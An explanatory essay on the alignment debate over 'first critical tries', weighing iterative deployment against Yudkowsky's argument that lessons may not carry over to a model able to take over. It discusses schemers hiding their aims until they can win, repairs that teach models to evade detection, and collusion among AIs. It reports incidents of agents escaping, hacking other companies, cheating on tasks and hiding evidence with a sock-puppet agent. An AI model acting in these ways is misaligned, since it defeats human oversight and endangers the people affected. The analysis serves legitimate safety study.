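Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, argues that the need to succeed the first time is alarming only if failure is fairly likely and safer experiments cannot teach enough. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since poison would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, but it doesn't worry anyone because poison is so unlikely. People have also done difficult things correctly the first time, such as landing on the Moon, after learning enough from less risky work that resembled the real mission.

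Carlsmith defines a critical try by a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone. AI systems could have this ability in four ways:

| Who has the ability | What would cause disaster | Prospects for preventing the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | That AI tries to take over | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Several AIs able to coordinate | They all choose to take over together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
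| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | Each seeks power at about the same time, perhaps during a war | Harder still, because cutting communication between them is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Each seeks power, and people fail to correct them | Easier than over a short time, because people can deal with one before the next |

Yudkowsky mostly had the first case in mind. Carlsmith thinks the world could avoid that case and should try to. But if one AI guards against another, safety also depends on the guards, and a critical try may come even if no single model is powerful enough to take over.

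Developers who passed one critical try might then build a still more powerful model, and they would have to make that one safe too. If each new generation above the dangerous level has a 95% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 20 in a row are all safe is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With a 99.9% chance each time, it is about 98%. A method that usually still works on the next generation is therefore good enough only while people can recover when it fails.

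### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI bases its case for iterative deployment on the expectation that progress will be gradual. In early 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had once imagined AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

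The strategy rests on three assumptions: each model is similar enough to the next for its failures to be informative, real use reveals failures that tests miss, and the developer corrects those failures before moving on. Earlier incidents support the second assumption well. Yudkowsky disputes the first, and whether the third holds depends on the company.

OpenAI had also presented its cautious release of GPT-2, an early text model, as a product of the old belief in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had taken part in that decision, objected that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment (Fortune, 2025), because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. On this view, a developer that expects gradual progress has at least as much reason to be careful at each step.

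MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan for preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) relies on unproven assumptions, and that the company should take responsibility for proving them. It also asks what "continuous" means, since a smooth change can still be very fast. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, had said that the company would significantly change its plans if the harms of continuous deployment outweighed the benefits.

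In July 2026, OpenAI said its experience with the long-running model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. Limited use had revealed faults that the company's tests missed. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and mainly involved a model never meant for release. Releasing models in small steps cannot protect people from a model that becomes dangerous between one release and the next. If that model were capable enough, the first critical try would happen inside the company.

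### The exchange over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI restated the argument in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. In its fictional example, a model called Sable develops its own goals while working on hard mathematical problems during one very large run.

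Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He praised the authors' honesty and agreed that AI would not become safe by itself. His main complaint was that they treat a gradual change as a sharp division. He argued that AI systems improve at different skills at different times, so there will be no single moment when they become superhuman. He did not believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour run.

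Barak expected failures to grow in size along with capability, perhaps exponentially, so that people would see many bad outcomes well before one that killed everyone. He accepted that they might explain away one failure after another and still end in disaster, but only after missing many chances to prevent it. He also agreed that current alignment methods were not good enough and that researchers needed new ones.

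Yudkowsky answered that people can learn only from failures they survive. He argued that approaching a fatal failure gradually does not remove the need to generalise to it from the survivable ones. He was frustrated that people kept mistaking this for a claim about sudden leaps in capability.

The book's supporters use an analogy about a colleague called Bob. They argue that testing whether Bob abuses his power as the pretend dictator of a town would reveal little about how he would act as the real dictator of a country, when nobody could remove him. Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, each with more real responsibility than the last. He thought it highly unlikely that they would all hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

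Another participant fairly read Barak as having in effect accepted the need to generalise and as arguing that it could be done. Barak described a series of problems in which developers use the first *n* to prepare for number *n* + 1. He denied that they would have to leap from stopping a model giving out drug recipes to stopping it taking over the world. When someone pressed him on whether AI could ever take over, he agreed that if all the models society relied on suddenly acted maliciously together, they could cause harm up to human extinction.

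Yudkowsky's reply therefore refutes the claim that gradual progress removes the problem, but it does not show that the last step is especially hard. As one reader put it, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions matters only if it affects something relevant. For Yudkowsky's side, the relevant change is in the model's incentive, because a misaligned model has a reason to behave well only until it can win.

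### Models that can hide their aims

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, broadly agreed with Barak that people would probably be able to study scheming models before these became dangerous, but he saw several ways the research could go badly. In one intermediate case, models above a capability level X could reliably hide their aims, but AI systems could take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, but their methods would have to keep working up to Y.

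Models just below X are the most relevant but also the hardest to study. Researchers will miss many of them, and may not be able to tell whether a repair has worked. The rate of misbehaviour they observe is the true rate multiplied by the share they detect. Here are three possible situations, with invented numbers:

| Situation | True rate | Share detected | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 5% | 80% | 4% |
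| After a repair that works | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |
| After a repair that teaches the model to hide | 5% | 8% | 0.4% |

The last two look identical to the developer.

Barak doubted that a model would hide its aims and wait for a later generation to act, because it would have to care only about taking over and to identify with its successors. Greenblatt asked whether this would change if the schemers were allies, each content for a later one to succeed. Barak conceded that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still expected research on current and upcoming models to yield useful insights, even if they showed that the problem was getting worse.

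Another commenter worked through an example of a patient model whose estimate of its chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day. Its behaviour looks normal until the estimate reaches 23%, when it attempts the takeover. A cautious company might trick a closely guarded copy into overestimating its chance by five points. The copy would then act on day 18, when its true chance was 18%, and if the company contained it, researchers could study a real attempt. But if the model waits until its estimate reaches 99%, the same trick produces an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The company would also need to know the model's threshold and its estimate, and there was no proven way to measure either.

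Barak objected that this treats AI as a single being that cares only about taking over. If several companies each ran many copies, some copies would probably make a mistake or be less patient. This is a good reason to expect some visible attempts to take over, but it is weaker for copies of one model, which may all reason alike and decide to wait.

### Whether dangerous models will fail visibly first

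The incidents so far fit Barak's expectation that harm would grow. In 2023 Bing Chat insulted people, and in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. People learned without a catastrophe that models would get around safeguards to finish a task.

Some of the behaviour was also covert. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano recounted an incident from UK AISI's testing of Claude. An agent posted malicious code on GitHub as part of a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done and used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that the request was reasonable. People discovered this, so at least some models attempt deception before they are good enough at it to avoid being caught.

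But this agent, like most of those in earlier incidents, seems to have been pursuing its assigned task. A model whose only goal is to finish a task has little reason to wait for years. Yudkowsky worries most about models that have some other goal and can work out that waiting will help them achieve it. Finding many models that misbehave recklessly is weak evidence about whether such models exist, because a model that was waiting would look well behaved.

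A visible failure also helps only if the right people recognise it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents inside OpenAI first escaped in May 2026, reached the internet in larger numbers in June, and began hacking other companies in July. They write that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and that outsiders learned only in August how much worse this was than OpenAI's first announcements had implied. They have an interest in a frightening account, but OpenAI itself admitted that its leaders had not understood the early signs. Barak had allowed for this when he wrote that people might explain failures away.

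### Whether the lessons carry over

Lessons have carried over best between similar models doing similar work. OpenAI used replays to forecast correctly that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.5, and tests built from real incidents were associated with safer behaviour in production. Lessons have carried over less well to new kinds of task. After Anthropic's chat-based repair, misbehaviour persisted when the same model worked as an agent, and Astra never attacked the bait in OpenAI's test but did attack outside targets in UK AISI's test.

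Barak can answer that developers found these gaps and are now training on a wider range of tasks, which is how a series of small steps should work, and Yudkowsky that none of the gaps involved a model that could win. Both are right about the record. It shows that the size of the difference between two situations matters a great deal, but not how large the difference will be between the last safe situation and the first critical one.

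The 2022 list correctly warned that problems may return after a first patch, as calculator hacking did, and that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect, as Google found. These correct predictions make the list more credible about the weaknesses of current methods, but they are weaker evidence for its central claim, since Christiano and Barak also expected early methods to fail and need replacing.

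### Whether there will be time

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, told Barak that he too expected AI progress to be continuous, but thought it would be very fast. He did not expect to see an AI scheme against its own company, take over a data centre, and then be caught before it could do worse. If that happened repeatedly before any AI could succeed, people would have several chances to learn how to control systems of that power.

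Barak found Kokotajlo's timeline too aggressive. In 2025 he pointed to METR's finding that the length of tasks AI could do was roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, a sixteenfold increase takes two years, which leaves time to study a failure and change how the next model is trained. If progress became ten times faster, the same increase would take about ten weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI's leaders had still not grasped how significant some signs from late May were. A delay that long would use up much of the ten weeks.

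In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025. Christiano discussed the estimate in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A doubling is far less than a tenfold acceleration, but it is some evidence for Kokotajlo's view. Even if Barak is right that every step will teach something, developers now have less time to apply what they learn before the next step.

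### What would separate the two sides

Both sides predicted that weak models would misbehave, that simple repairs would leave faults behind, and that more capable models could do more damage. Observing more of this will not settle the dispute. Their positions imply different expectations on narrower questions:

| What researchers could observe | Barak's view implies | Yudkowsky's view implies |
|---|---|---|
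| Covert misbehaviour in successive models | Changes gradually enough to track | May vanish from view, then return after a sharp gain in capability |
| New kinds of serious failure | Milder forms appear in weaker models | Some have no useful milder form |
| Alignment methods used unchanged on stronger models | Weaken gradually | Several may fail at about the same time |
| Attempts by AI to seize control | Several failed ones, growing in scale | Few or none by a model that expects to win by waiting |

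A developer could test part of this dispute by keeping an alignment method unchanged, publishing a forecast of how well it will work on the next model, and checking the result. If several methods suddenly failed together, Yudkowsky's case would become much stronger. A long run of accurate forecasts would make Barak's more plausible, but could not prove it, because those models would all still be too weak to take over. Yudkowsky (2016), discussing which alignment problems would turn out to be hard, already worried about whether experience could settle such a disagreement before it mattered.

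Barak calls the book's position "anti-empirical" because its authors can dismiss any good result as coming from the time before. He asked what evidence from current AI would change Yudkowsky's expectations. In reply, a commenter sympathetic to the book asked for near-zero failure on alignment tasks within a model's ability. Models should almost never refuse wrongly, help when they ought to refuse, worsen a user's psychosis, delete whole codebases or lie in their chain of thought. The commenter argued that developers say they will keep such problems under control, so they should show that they can before building more capable models. The commenter would also have accepted a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by modern standards. Either result would have raised the commenter's confidence in developers' plans, but probably wouldn't have changed the overall verdict.

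Models do not yet meet the first demand. In real use, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 1 in 480 replies. Astra has come much closer to meeting it on some tests, including Apollo's research task, but not on UK AISI's security challenges.

The demand is reasonable because these tasks are easier than aligning a model that could take over, so persistent failure on them is a bad sign. Success would be harder to interpret. Another reader warned that if researchers aim to drive a failure rate to zero, every reduction will look like progress, even when the model is only hiding its failures. Near-zero failure rates would be persuasive only if they also held in real use and on unfamiliar tasks.

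### Positions in late 2026

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited the recent pace of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. He saw a meaningful risk that rapid acceleration would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He thought AI might be able to fully automate AI research within several months or several years.

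He repeated the warning in that year's Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow it down, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even if they did.

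In his interview with Patel, Christiano put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development went at full speed. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution while progress was accelerating. These estimates are one expert's judgements, but they carry weight partly because Christiano had criticised Yudkowsky in 2022 for being overconfident.

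Christiano's view still differs from Yudkowsky's. He thinks doom is about as likely as not, rather than nearly certain, and much of his concern is about time and institutions. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that "our brakes are not good enough". He described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, while competition discouraged any company from stopping alone. He wanted developers to slow down at once, by which he meant not training GPT-7 or other larger, smarter models until they had the means to slow down later. Developers could then keep iterating on existing models, with more time between steps.

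Leaders at OpenAI have also moved towards setting conditions on further progress. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years and says nobody is prepared for the consequences. He says OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary but could not solve the problem alone, so he calls for international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

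In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This keeps the gradual approach but makes each step conditional. To answer Yudkowsky's argument, the companies would have to agree beforehand on what evidence from one level would justify moving to the next, and be willing to stop without it.
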